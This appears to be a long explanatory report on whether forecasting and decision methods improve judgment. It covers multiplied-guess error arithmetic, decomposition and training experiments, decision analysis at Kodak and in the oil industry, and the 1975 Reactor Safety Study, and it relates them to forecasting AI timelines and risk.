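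### The arithmetic of multiplied guesses

Suppose a forecaster estimates how many copies of an AI system a company could run in 2030 by multiplying five guesses, such as the number of chips it will own and the number of copies each chip can run. Each guess is wrong by a factor of two and is as likely to be too high as too low. In 10 cases out of 16, the errors mostly cancel and the answer is off by a factor of two. In five cases it is off by a factor of eight. In the remaining case, all five guesses are wrong in the same direction and the answer is off by a factor of 32.

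A single figure for the typical error comes from measuring errors in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. A factor of two is 0.30 orders of magnitude. Independent errors partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of guesses:

typical error = 0.30 × √5 ≈ 0.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4.7.

Decomposition is therefore worthwhile here only if a direct guess would typically be off by more than that.

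One very bad guess can account for nearly all of the total error. If one of the five guesses is off by a factor of 1,000 (three orders of magnitude) and the other four are typically off by a factor of about 2 (0.30 orders of magnitude), the typical total error is √(3² + 4 × 0.30²) ≈ 3.06 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1,150. Getting the other four guesses exactly right would reduce it only to 1,000.

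The combined error also grows when the individual errors share a cause. If the same optimism affects all five guesses, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error rises from 4.7 to about 15. According to *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, decomposition by multiplication is especially sensitive to this problem. The reluctance to give any premise a very high probability, which Carlsmith discussed, is an error of this kind because it biases every stage of an argument in the same direction.

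Some models do not simply multiply their inputs, so a large error in one input does not always make the answer wrong by the same factor. In the toy model of time horizons, a target that is a thousand times too high adds about ten doublings, or 40 months at a four-month doubling time. An error of that size could still ruin a funder's plans.

### When decomposition helped

MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or from parts that the researchers had chosen. They measured accuracy by the *error ratio*, which is the larger of the estimate and the correct answer divided by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1. The table gives the average (geometric mean) error ratios.

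| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
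| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition gave better estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. It gave worse estimates for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the improvement for large quantities as about twentyfold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

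MacGregor and Armstrong think decomposition helps with large numbers because people have little feeling for them. An earlier paper by Armstrong misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone questioning it. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, MacGregor and Armstrong again found that decomposition helped with large, uncertain quantities. In one study, it cut the typical error on six such quantities from a factor of 99 to 3, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 on five easier ones.

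The parts also have to be easier to estimate than the whole. The parts of the problem about Argentine immigrants were not easier, since people disagreed about each one as much as about the total. One part was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of about two. A forecaster could look that number up, so the experiment probably understates how well decomposition works for people with access to data.

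The number of years until AI automates some job is uncertain but not too large to grasp, so these results give little reason to expect decomposition to improve forecasts of when this will happen. They are more encouraging for some very large quantities in a timeline model, such as the total computing power needed to train a system. Decomposition might also improve estimates of very small probabilities, but MacGregor and Armstrong did not test any.

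They suggest a check that does not require knowing the answer. Several people estimate the whole both directly and from its parts, and if the direct estimates agree more closely, the forecaster should use those. The check picks the more accurate method in nine of the ten problems in the table. It fails for car accidents, where decomposition helped most, because people's direct estimates agreed fairly well but nearly all were far too low. (The reported spread of the decomposed estimates implies an error ratio of at least 2.7, not 1.9, but the gain would still be the largest in the table.) Forecasters of AI could run this check today, but close agreement among them might also reflect a shared mistake.

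### Training forecasters

The best randomized evidence on forecasting comes from a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of experiments by the Good Judgment Project, one of five competing university teams. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training, and varied whether volunteers worked alone or in teams. The volunteers then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

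Probability training and scenario training each took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from existing models, polls and experts, to extend trends, and to watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. Both improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more.

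The Brier scores below come from the second year, when the study no longer included scenario training. Mellers and colleagues summed the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their score on a yes-or-no question is twice what the method in the first section would give. Lower scores are better under both methods.

| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
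| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and working in a team helped more. The superforecasters did best by far, but the project had picked them for their first-year results, so their scores mostly show that some people forecast better than others. Over four years of tournaments, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

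These are good results for such a short course, but nobody in the trials had to build a model. The trained forecasters learned to use numbers that already existed and to combine them sensibly. A later version of the course included advice to consult mathematical and statistical models, but the trials tested the course as a whole, so we can't tell how much that advice contributed.

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave 991 people an AI chat assistant to consult on six forecasting questions. Some had an assistant instructed to follow the methods of superforecasters, some had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and the rest had a weaker assistant that offered no forecasts. The first two groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than the third. In the main analysis, those two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, although the group with the superforecasting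 assistant did better once the researchers left out one unusual question. The two stronger assistants may have helped mainly by providing extra information or a second opinion.

### Software for making decisions

Forecasters usually want a number, but funders also have to choose between options. The *Analytic Hierarchy Process* (AHP) is a popular method for making these choices. The user compares the criteria two at a time, saying how much more one matters than the other, and then compares the options two at a time on each criterion. Software turns these comparisons into weights for the criteria and an overall score for each option.

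Williams, Dennis and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of DSS Use and Information Load on Errors and Decision Quality*, tested AHP on 64 business students who had to choose one of four applicants to a university. Three admissions officers had confirmed that one applicant was clearly the best. Half the students used AHP software, a decision support system (DSS), and half used pencil and paper. Some applications listed seven criteria and others nine, but only grades and test scores mattered.

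Of the 32 students who used the software, 21 chose the right applicant, the same number as among the 32 who worked without it. The software users took 35 minutes on average, compared with 7 for the others. With seven criteria, 14 of 16 unaided students were right, compared with 10 of 16 software users. With nine criteria, 7 of 16 unaided students were right, compared with 11 of 16 software users. The software helped students recognize the important criteria, to which its users gave about 79% of the total weight, compared with 66% for unaided students. But some software users made mechanical mistakes, such as entering a wrong value, which no unaided student did. The experiment was small and could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

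Williams and colleagues did not measure satisfaction in this experiment, although Hubbard and Samuelson say in their article for INFORMS that AHP users were more satisfied with their choices. The experiment therefore does not show that AHP made people feel better without helping them. In another AHP experiment, from 1995, groups using AHP to choose whom to promote were more satisfied with the process than unaided groups, but the experiment did not measure whether they chose well.

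Other decision aids have worked better. *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (1988) describes an eight-week business game played by teams of three in two sections of a university course. Teams in the section that had decision software made significantly better decisions. They were slower at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week, so the extra time that AHP took might also shrink with practice. However, the researchers compared two whole sections, so other differences between them could have affected the result. Of the eleven earlier experiments they reviewed, six showed an improvement, four showed no difference and one showed worse decisions with the aid.

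Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues (2001), in *How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations*, used two real business cases. They randomly assigned 56 pairs of MBA students to work with or without a model, and gave every pair the same data in a spreadsheet. In one case, the students chose 20 customers of an electrical equipment company for extra marketing. Based on what had happened when the company used the model, pairs with the model would have gained about $5.1 million in sales and pairs without it $3.2 million. But simply picking the 20 largest customers, as a sales manager in the case had recommended, would have gained $4.9 million, almost as much as the pairs with the model.

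In the other case, pairs of students decided how many sales representatives a drug company should employ and how to divide them among seven products. Average profit was $268 million with the model and $253 million without it. The researchers calculated these profits from the same sales estimates that the model used, so a pair that followed the model was almost bound to score well. The company's real sales had closely matched the estimates, but few models of AI futures have passed a test like that. Lilien and colleagues chose two prize-winning models that had already worked.

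Three senior professors then rated the students' recommendations without knowing who had used a model. They could not tell the two groups' work apart, and they gave higher marks to longer reports. Clemen's definition of weak effectiveness relies on informed judges like these, who in this case missed a real improvement. A funder who reads a long and careful report on AI timelines could make the opposite mistake and see an improvement where there is none.

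Medicine has by far the most trials. *Patient decision aids* are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options for a treatment or test and how likely each outcome is. In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues published an updated Cochrane review of 209 randomized trials with about 108,000 participants. People who used decision aids scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale, were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, felt better informed, and more often made choices that matched their values. Earlier editions of the review found no difference in general health or anxiety.

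These trials are good evidence that presenting numbers clearly can help people understand a decision. The doctors who write the aids usually have data on thousands of patients, so researchers can check whether a reader's idea of the risk is accurate, but nobody has such data on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### Confidence without accuracy

People can also become surer of a judgment without making it better. Hubbard and Samuelson cite two studies of this. In a 2008 study by Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie, people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy as they received more information. In a 1995 study by Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez, people predicted sports results before and after talking to somebody else. Talking made them more confident but no more accurate. Heath and Gonzalez suggested that people use such conversations less to collect information than to construct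 reasons for what they already think. Williams and colleagues cite a similar result from 1974, in which people with more information made worse choices but were more satisfied and more certain.

The Good Judgment Project's teams were more accurate than people working alone, which seems to contradict the study of conversations. But the teams worked together for months, received training in how to challenge each other's forecasts, and saw their Brier scores. People who discuss an AI timeline model with colleagues rarely see scores for their forecasts, so they may be more like the sports predictors.

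Using a model can have the same effect. Lilien and colleagues summarize a 1994 experiment on production planning by Fred Davis and Jeffrey Kottemann, in which people could change a model's inputs and see the results. The participants thought this had improved their performance when it hadn't, and they failed to notice large, real differences. In another experiment, people with a more precise forecasting model earned higher profits than people with a less precise one, but did not find their model more useful or feel more confident. An interactive AI timeline model might give its users a feeling of control, whether or not its structure is right.

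Decomposition had the opposite effect on confidence. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments, people who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. People who used decomposition expected 33%, and 9% were. Both groups were badly overconfident, but the decomposition group slightly less so. Estimating several parts may remind people how little they know about each one, whereas reading a finished model does not.

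### From known answers to distant futures

Short tasks with known answers can show whether a procedure improves judgment or people merely like it. They also reveal mistakes that people make on any subject. Whether the question is about wheat or AI in 2040, people who enter dozens of numbers into software will mistype some of them, and errors with a common cause will not cancel out.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about whether people can build a good model. MacGregor and Armstrong chose the parts for their participants, and the business students received models that somebody else had built and tested. The participants only had to fill in or use a given structure, whereas much of the difficulty in AI forecasting is choosing one. Forecasters can't look up the parts of an AI forecast, so they often can't tell whether those parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

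The short time span is another limit. Questions in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Training helped in the first week of a question as well as later, which is mildly encouraging, but three months is much shorter than twenty years. Over three months, most things stay the same and past frequencies are a good guide, while forecasts of transformative AI are about when those frequencies will stop applying.

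Researchers could run a closer test by randomly assigning forecasters to build a small model or write out their reasoning in prose before answering the same questions about AI. The questions would need to resolve within a year or two and cover more than one trend. A third group could extend last year's figures, since the sales manager's rule nearly matched a prize-winning model. Researchers could also ask forecasters how confident they were, to see whether building a model improved their accuracy or only raised their confidence.

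## Decision analysis in organizations: what has been measured

Many companies use decision analysis on real problems, with more time and money than the students in laboratory experiments had. Newman, Begg and Welsh (2018) illustrate its steps in *Why are decisions for oil and gas projects not always made…* with the example of a car that has broken down beyond repair. The owner must first define the decision, because choosing a new car involves different options from choosing a way to get around. She then lists her options, objectives and what she knows, works out which option best meets her objectives, and acts on the answer.

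### A tree and its expected values

A company can set out its options and their uncertain results as a *decision tree*. For example, the tree for a firm that has designed a new camera might have branches for launching it now, testing it in one region first, and selling the design to a competitor.

```
Launch now ------+-- strong demand (40%):  +$100 million
                 +-- weak demand (60%):     -$40 million

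Test first ------+-- strong demand (40%):   +$75 million
                 +-- weak demand (60%):      -$5 million

Sell the design ---- certain:               +$10 million
```

The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Launching now has an expected value of 0.4 × $100 million − 0.6 × $40 million = $16 million. Testing first costs $5 million, and the delay reduces the profit from a successful launch, but the firm can cancel the camera if demand is weak. Testing first has the highest expected value, $27 million. It remains the best option if the probability of strong demand is between about 19% and 58%, so managers who disagree with the 40% estimate may still accept the recommendation.

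It is much harder to find out whether the analysis helped. If the firm sells the design, it never learns what it would have earned by launching the product itself. It also doesn't know what its managers would have chosen without the analysis. If they would have sold the design anyway, the analysis added nothing, even if its advice was sound.

Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose researchers randomly assigned identical firms to launch at once or to test first. Testing is worth $11 million more on average, but results vary so widely that the researchers would need about 400 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standards. No company faces the same decision 400 times. Feedback is also slow. In the oil industry, several years often pass between the final investment decision and the start of production, and steady production takes longer still.

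### A billion dollars at Kodak

*The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999* (Clemen and Kwit, 2001) is the best-known attempt to put a value on decision analysis in one company. Using Kodak's records, Clemen and Kwit estimated that decision analysis contributed around a billion dollars over those ten years. They also credited it with encouraging careful thought about strategy and a better understanding of risk.

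Robert Clemen later explained the calculation in his chapter for Kugler and colleagues. For each project, he and Kwit took the expected value of the option that Kodak chose and subtracted the average expected value of the other options in the analysis. In the camera example, the other two options average $13 million, so the estimated value of the analysis would be $14 million.

A company can also compare its choice with the *momentum strategy*, what it would have done without the analysis. By this measure, the camera analysis is worth $11 million if the managers had planned to launch at once, and nothing if they had already planned to test. This is closer to what a company wants to know, but someone has to document the original plan.

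Because the method averages the other options, adding one with an expected value of −$60 million to the tree raises the credit for the same choice from $14 million to about $38 million.

Both measures also rely on the analysts' own estimates. If the true chance of strong demand were 15% instead of 40%, testing first would be worth $7 million, and the firm should have sold the design for $10 million. Its records would still show $14 million of value from the analysis, even though the analysis recommended the worse option.

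Random errors inflate the credit too, because of the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, the best-looking of three worthless options seems to be worth 0.85 on average. The other two average −0.42, so the Kodak method would credit the analysis with about 1.27 for a choice that made no difference. If a typical error were $10 million instead of 1, the credit for 80 such projects would total about a billion dollars. Kodak's real options surely differed in value, so this could explain only part of the total. Newman and colleagues note that oil and gas projects have often cost more, taken longer and produced less than forecast, as one would expect if companies approve the projects with the most flattering estimates.

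A billion-dollar total is also weak evidence about whether the typical analysis was worth its cost, because one analysis of a major product line can be worth more than dozens of small ones combined.

Clemen presented the Kodak calculation as a measure of weak effectiveness, since it compares options before anyone has experienced the results. *Making decision research useful* (2006), an essay by a decision analyst, criticizes published success stories, including the one about Kodak, for not really documenting how the analysis influenced the decision maker or how much it helped. In the analyst's experience, which he admits may not be representative, the satisfied clients are often the staff who commission an analysis, not the people who make the decision.

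### Kodak's bankruptcy

Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012, although it had tried hard to adapt, according to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025). It invested billions of dollars in copiers, pharmaceuticals and digital photography, and in the mid-2000s it had the largest share of the digital camera market. By then, many competitors had entered and driven down prices, and few companies could make a lasting profit from digital cameras. The bankruptcy alone therefore doesn't show that Kodak's decision making was poor.

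The bankruptcy does not show that the analyses were bad. It came more than a decade after the study's last year, and Kodak might have failed sooner without the analyses. Kodak made one of its most expensive bets, the $5.1 billion purchase of Sterling Drug, in 1988, before the period that Clemen and Kwit studied. A billion dollars over ten years was also modest for a company with a market value of over $26 billion in 1996.

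But the bankruptcy is a reminder that the billion consists of forecasts. Film sales began to decline in 2001, so any analysis from the 1990s that assumed growing film profits after that probably overstated the value of its recommendation, and Kodak may never have earned some of the billion. A company can also choose well among the options for each project and still lose its main business.

In the late 1950s, Paul Barbee, a sales manager at Kodak, extrapolated from Kodak's one copier for every 100 employees to a million copiers worldwide. In 1959, Xerox introduced a machine that copied onto plain paper at the touch of a button. The whole copier market had been worth $185 million in 1957, but by 1977 plain-paper copying alone was worth $2.9 billion in the United States. Barbee had measured his main input and his formula was easy to check, but he assumed that offices would go on using copiers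 as Kodak did. A model of AI progress that extends one trend has the same weakness.

### Agreement and adoption

Some researchers have measured benefits other than money. Schilling, Oeser and Schaub (2007), in *How Effective Are Decision Analyses?*, distinguish the quality of the decision process, the quality of the model's results, and the long-term consequences. They concentrated on the first two and tried out their measures in six case studies. One measure compares a decision analysis with the organization's existing way of making decisions. The other compares group members' preferences before and after the analysis to see whether they converged.

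Agreement is useful because people who support a decision are more likely to carry it out. But a group can agree on a mistake, and a before-and-after comparison of the same people cannot separate the effect of the analysis from the effect of several meetings with colleagues. A sceptic would most want to know about the long-term consequences.

Surveys of adoption provide indirect evidence, because we might expect managers to keep using a method that works. *Psychological and Organizational Factors Influencing Decision Process Innovation* (See and Clemen, 2005) reports a survey of 160 managers, nearly all of them alumni of one executive business programme. About a third of the alumni contacted replied. Around 70% of respondents said their organization had used some form of decision analysis in the past year, and on average they estimated they used it for 40% of their decisions.

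These figures are probably too high. Managers with business degrees are more likely than others to know the methods, and the questionnaire counted techniques as general as scenario analysis and ways of thinking up new options. The most popular quantitative tool was multiattribute utility, a formal method that weighs several objectives and combines them into one score. Of the 160 managers, 108 said their organization used it, nearly all of those who reported using any decision analysis. Many of them probably had something much less formal in mind. Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of decision analysis, estimated that out of every 1,000 decisions that deserve careful thought, 40 get systematic thought and only ten get a quantitative analysis. His figures are also guesses, but the gap between 1% and 40% suggests that estimates of use depend heavily on what counts as decision analysis.

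See and Clemen also studied why managers adopt or avoid these methods. Organizations that had to answer to the public, the law or their own staff for their decisions used more quantitative tools. Organizations whose managers thought decision analysis diminished their own value used fewer. In organizations with few formal rules, each extra point on this seven-point scale of perceived threat went with about 20% fewer tools. In organizations with many formal rules, this association almost disappeared. Whether managers considered the methods useful generally did not predict how many their organization used. How widely organizations use the methods is therefore poor evidence of whether they work.

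Newman and colleagues found a similar gap between belief and practice in the oil and gas industry. They interviewed 34 senior people and received 78 responses to an online survey, which about half of the interviewees probably also answered. In the survey, 94% agreed at least slightly that major project decisions should use decision analysis, but only 50% agreed that these decisions do use it, and 36% disagreed. Most respondents (55%) said they relied mainly on experience and judgment, and 97% agreed that schedules often drive projects.

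Many of those who endorsed decision analysis may not have known much about it. Only 4% of the survey respondents called themselves unfamiliar with it. But in the interviews, the 19 people who said they knew a standard checklist of its six elements could name only 2.4 of them on average, and nobody named all six. The survey also didn't define the term, so some respondents may have taken it to mean any careful thought about a decision.

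Newman and colleagues mostly invited people they knew to take the survey, and about two thirds of the participants worked for two companies. The researchers also assumed that decision analysis makes good outcomes more likely. The survey did not test this assumption, but it does show that experienced people approve of the method. Similarly, an AI safety funder who asked grantmakers whether they should use timeline models would learn little about whether the models improve grants.

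### Forecasts checked against results

Hubbard and Samuelson report that, in over a hundred NASA missions, Monte Carlo simulations and models based on past missions consistently forecast costs, schedules and the risk of failure better than the project's own scientists and engineers did. The scientists and engineers had scored risks on a scale, such as one to five. This claim is stronger than the Kodak figure because it is based on comparing forecasts with outcomes, and a hundred missions is a reasonable sample.

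But simulation may not be why the NASA analysts forecast better. They also used historical data and training in estimating probabilities, and formulas based on past cases often beat experts even without simulation. Scientists who want their mission to go ahead also have a reason to underestimate its cost that outside analysts don't. It is unclear, too, how a score of four out of five was converted into a cost forecast that could be compared with the simulation's.

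Hubbard has an interest in the answer because he runs a consultancy, Hubbard Decision Research, and the evidence comes from his own 2009 book on risk management. This is a good reason to want an independent analysis of the same missions, though it doesn't make the claim false.

He and Samuelson say that simulation also appears to outperform softer methods at oil exploration companies, but their article gives no figures. Even a measured link between a company's methods and its results would be hard to interpret, because profitable companies can afford more analysts, and well-run companies may adopt formal methods along with many other good habits. Researchers would get better evidence by following companies before and after they adopt the methods and comparing them with similar companies that didn't.

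If the NASA result is right, it is encouraging for AI forecasters who have comparable past cases. They have such cases for estimating the cost of the next large data centre, because companies have built many, but not for estimating when AI will automate AI research. The NASA analysts would likewise have lost much of their advantage if they had been forecasting the first space mission.

### The missing trials

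Clemen proposed his medical trials because almost nobody had compared decision methods by their results. Of the medical studies he cited in 2008, two found that decision analysis can change patients' choices about hepatitis B and about an irregular heartbeat, but they did not track the patients' health afterwards. In another, physicians diagnosed kidney lesions from old patient records for which the researchers already knew the correct diagnosis. The physicians who used decision analysis tended to diagnose more accurately, which should lead to better treatment, but their answers did not affect any patient's treatment.

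The oil industry survey, published ten years later, still collected opinions rather than results. The closest study to the trial Clemen wanted was on entrepreneurs. Arnaldo Camuffo, Alfonso Gambardella and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and gave both ten training sessions. They taught one group to predict how well its business ideas would do and to test the predictions rigorously, as scientists do, while the other group followed its own intuitions. Over about a year, the start-ups with the scientific training performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea.

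This is evidence of strong effectiveness because it concerns what happened to the companies, not how participants felt about the training. But the researchers taught a general way of thinking, without requiring probabilities or decision trees, and participants could test their predictions on customers within weeks. Forecasters can rarely test a claim about AI in 2035 that quickly.

Organizations can collect some of the missing evidence themselves. Before commissioning an analysis, a funder could write down which grants it would make without one. After fifty decisions, it would know how often the analysis had changed its choice. If the analysis almost never did, it could have improved only a few decisions. If it often did, the funder could follow up both the projects it funded and those it rejected, since some rejected projects would have found money elsewhere, and their results would show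 part of what the funder had turned down.

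## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

A company that uses decision analysis can eventually compare some of its forecasts with results. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had no catastrophic accidents at commercial nuclear power plants to learn from when, in 1972, it wanted to know how likely one was. Even by 1975, American plants cooled by ordinary water had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. That record was still compatible with one melt about every 70 reactor-years, which would be far too often for a country expecting to run 100 reactors.

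The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a frustrating search for accident probabilities over several decades, and a difficult debate inside the AEC about whether to go ahead with the study. The immediate reason for the study was the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. The AEC wanted a basis for advising on the act, according to a policy statement that Joseph Hendrie (1979), then chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), sent to Congress.

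The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its document number, WASH-1400, in October 1975. The commission had taken over nuclear regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission that January. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took about 60 people three years and cost four million dollars.

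### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of accidents that had never happened from the probabilities of smaller failures that had occurred. They borrowed two techniques from the Defense Department and NASA. An *event tree* starts with one failure and follows what could happen next, depending on which safety systems work. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to its possible causes.

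Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The event tree has two branches.

```
Pipe breaks (1 in 10,000 reactor-years)
  |
  +-- emergency cooling works (99 in 100):  core stays intact
  |
  +-- emergency cooling fails (1 in 100):   core melts

(1 in 1,000,000 reactor-years)
```

The emergency cooling may never have failed, so the figure of one in 100 comes from a fault tree, which combines the failure rates of the system's parts. For example, the cooling might fail if a valve sticks, which happens 0.75% of the time, or if both of two pumps fail. If each pump independently fails 5% of the time, both fail 0.25% of the time, so the total chance of failure is about 1%.

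The fault tree also shows what to fix. A third pump would reduce the failure rate only from 1% to about 0.76%, but a perfect valve would reduce it to 0.25%. The ranking would be the same if the valve's failure rate were twice as high and the pumps' somewhat higher, so an engineer can rely on it without trusting the total failure rate.

Multiplying one in 10,000 by one in 100 assumes that the cooling is no more likely to fail when a pipe has just broken than on any other day. But an earthquake could break the pipe and also cut power to the pumps, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If the cooling fails after one pipe break in 10, the core melts once in 100,000 reactor-years, ten times the original estimate. Testing the pumps on ordinary days would not reveal the error, because they would still fail at the expected rate.

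### Safer than meteorites

The team traced thousands of accident paths and combined the resulting releases of radioactivity with weather and population data, which gave 140,000 cases to calculate. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year of a melt among the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980. They thought most melts would kill nobody, because the containment building and the ground would trap most of the radioactivity.

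Most readers saw only the executive summary. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, and said a meteorite was equally likely to kill that many Americans. It claimed that fires, explosions, dam failures and other familiar disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to cause large numbers of deaths. The NRC repeated this comparison in its press release and called the report "soundly based and impressive".

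The comparison with meteorites counted only people who would die soon after the accident. At the severity the team expected once in a million reactor-years, an accident would cause fewer than ten such deaths, but also about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades. That would be about 5,000 cancers over thirty years. They would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers the same population would get each year anyway, but that doesn't justify leaving them out of the comparison.

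### The reviews

The American Physical Society published its own assessment of reactor safety in 1975 and called for much more safety research, but its group did not review WASH-1400, as *Physics Today* noted at the time. The Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) and challenged the government's use of it as evidence that reactors were safe.

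The most influential review came from seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. The NRC appointed them in 1977 after Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its summary. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues called the method sound and the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities, provided there was enough data. They could not tell whether the estimate for core melts was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, which the summary gave as a factor of five in either direction.

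One of their examples was a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a trillion. If all three failed in 1% of the cases where one did, the figure would be one in a million. The team knew that the truth lay between these figures, and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average gives one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". Commenters on Bates's model of AI risk later argued about the same choice between averages.

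The group thought it would have been better to give only a range when the data were this poor. During a test, the operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found the system that inserts the rods inoperable. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, the NRC's staff estimated a failure rate four to five times higher than the study's.

Understating uncertainty can also make the average risk look too low. The study reported medians, which some readers mistook for averages. The team usually assumed a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. If 90% of such a distribution lies within a factor of five of a median of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the average is about one in 12,000. With the same median and a factor of 20, the average rises to about one in 3,800.

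A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 tested the team's assumptions. A worker started it by accident, and it disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. After five and a half hours the operators lost control of the last four pressure relief valves, but they restored control in time. The team had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents, so they added an analysis of this fire to the final report. They calculated a 63% chance that the four valves would have failed earlier, when the reactor was boiling off its water faster.

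This calculation assumed that the valves failed at random, but they ran on compressed air from a shared tank, which had emptied after repeated use. Lewis and his colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

They also thought the team had probably given plant workers too little credit, since workers had saved Browns Ferry by improvising. This would make the estimate too high, while neglecting common causes would make it too low, and nobody knew how to weigh one error against the other. In *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when an interviewer asked if the findings might be right with no way of measuring whether they were.

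Science Applications, Inc., was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* used critiques by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, to argue that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12. It agreed with Lewis's group that the error bars were too narrow, and suggested a factor of 13. By contrast, Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's group, doubted that anyone could use the method to show that melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

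Lewis and his colleagues accepted guessed probabilities in principle, noting that the final odds at a racetrack are the guesses of experienced people and match the results remarkably well. They worried more about guesses where nobody had any experience, such as the chance that a reactor's pressure vessel would burst. They also complained that the report was nearly a foot thick, had no index, and was so hard to follow that outside experts could not review it properly. The summary was easy to follow, but they thought it described the report poorly and was written to soothe the public.

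On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings and withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, and told its staff to send out copies only with the Lewis report attached. But it supported wider use of the study's method. Staff could use it to compare designs and rank accident sequences, but not to calculate absolute probabilities of failure without adequate data.

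### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps supplying its steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped.

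Rasmussen's team concluded that unplanned shutdowns, small leaks and human error contributed significantly to the risk, and all three later occurred at Three Mile Island. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues warned that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the study's ranking of risks. The study did lead to at least one repair. Its analysis of pressurized-water reactors, the type used at Three Mile Island, found that a check valve problem was the biggest contributor to the risk of a melt, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978.

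The accident at Three Mile Island made the study respectable again. The American Nuclear Society says the study "prophetically" identified the weaknesses behind the accident. That is a little generous, because small leaks and human error are broad categories, and the team had studied only two reactors in detail, neither of them at Three Mile Island. Lewis's group had also listed operators making an accident much worse as inherently hard to analyse. Still, a regulator who had followed the study's ranking would have paid more attention to the kind of accident that happened.

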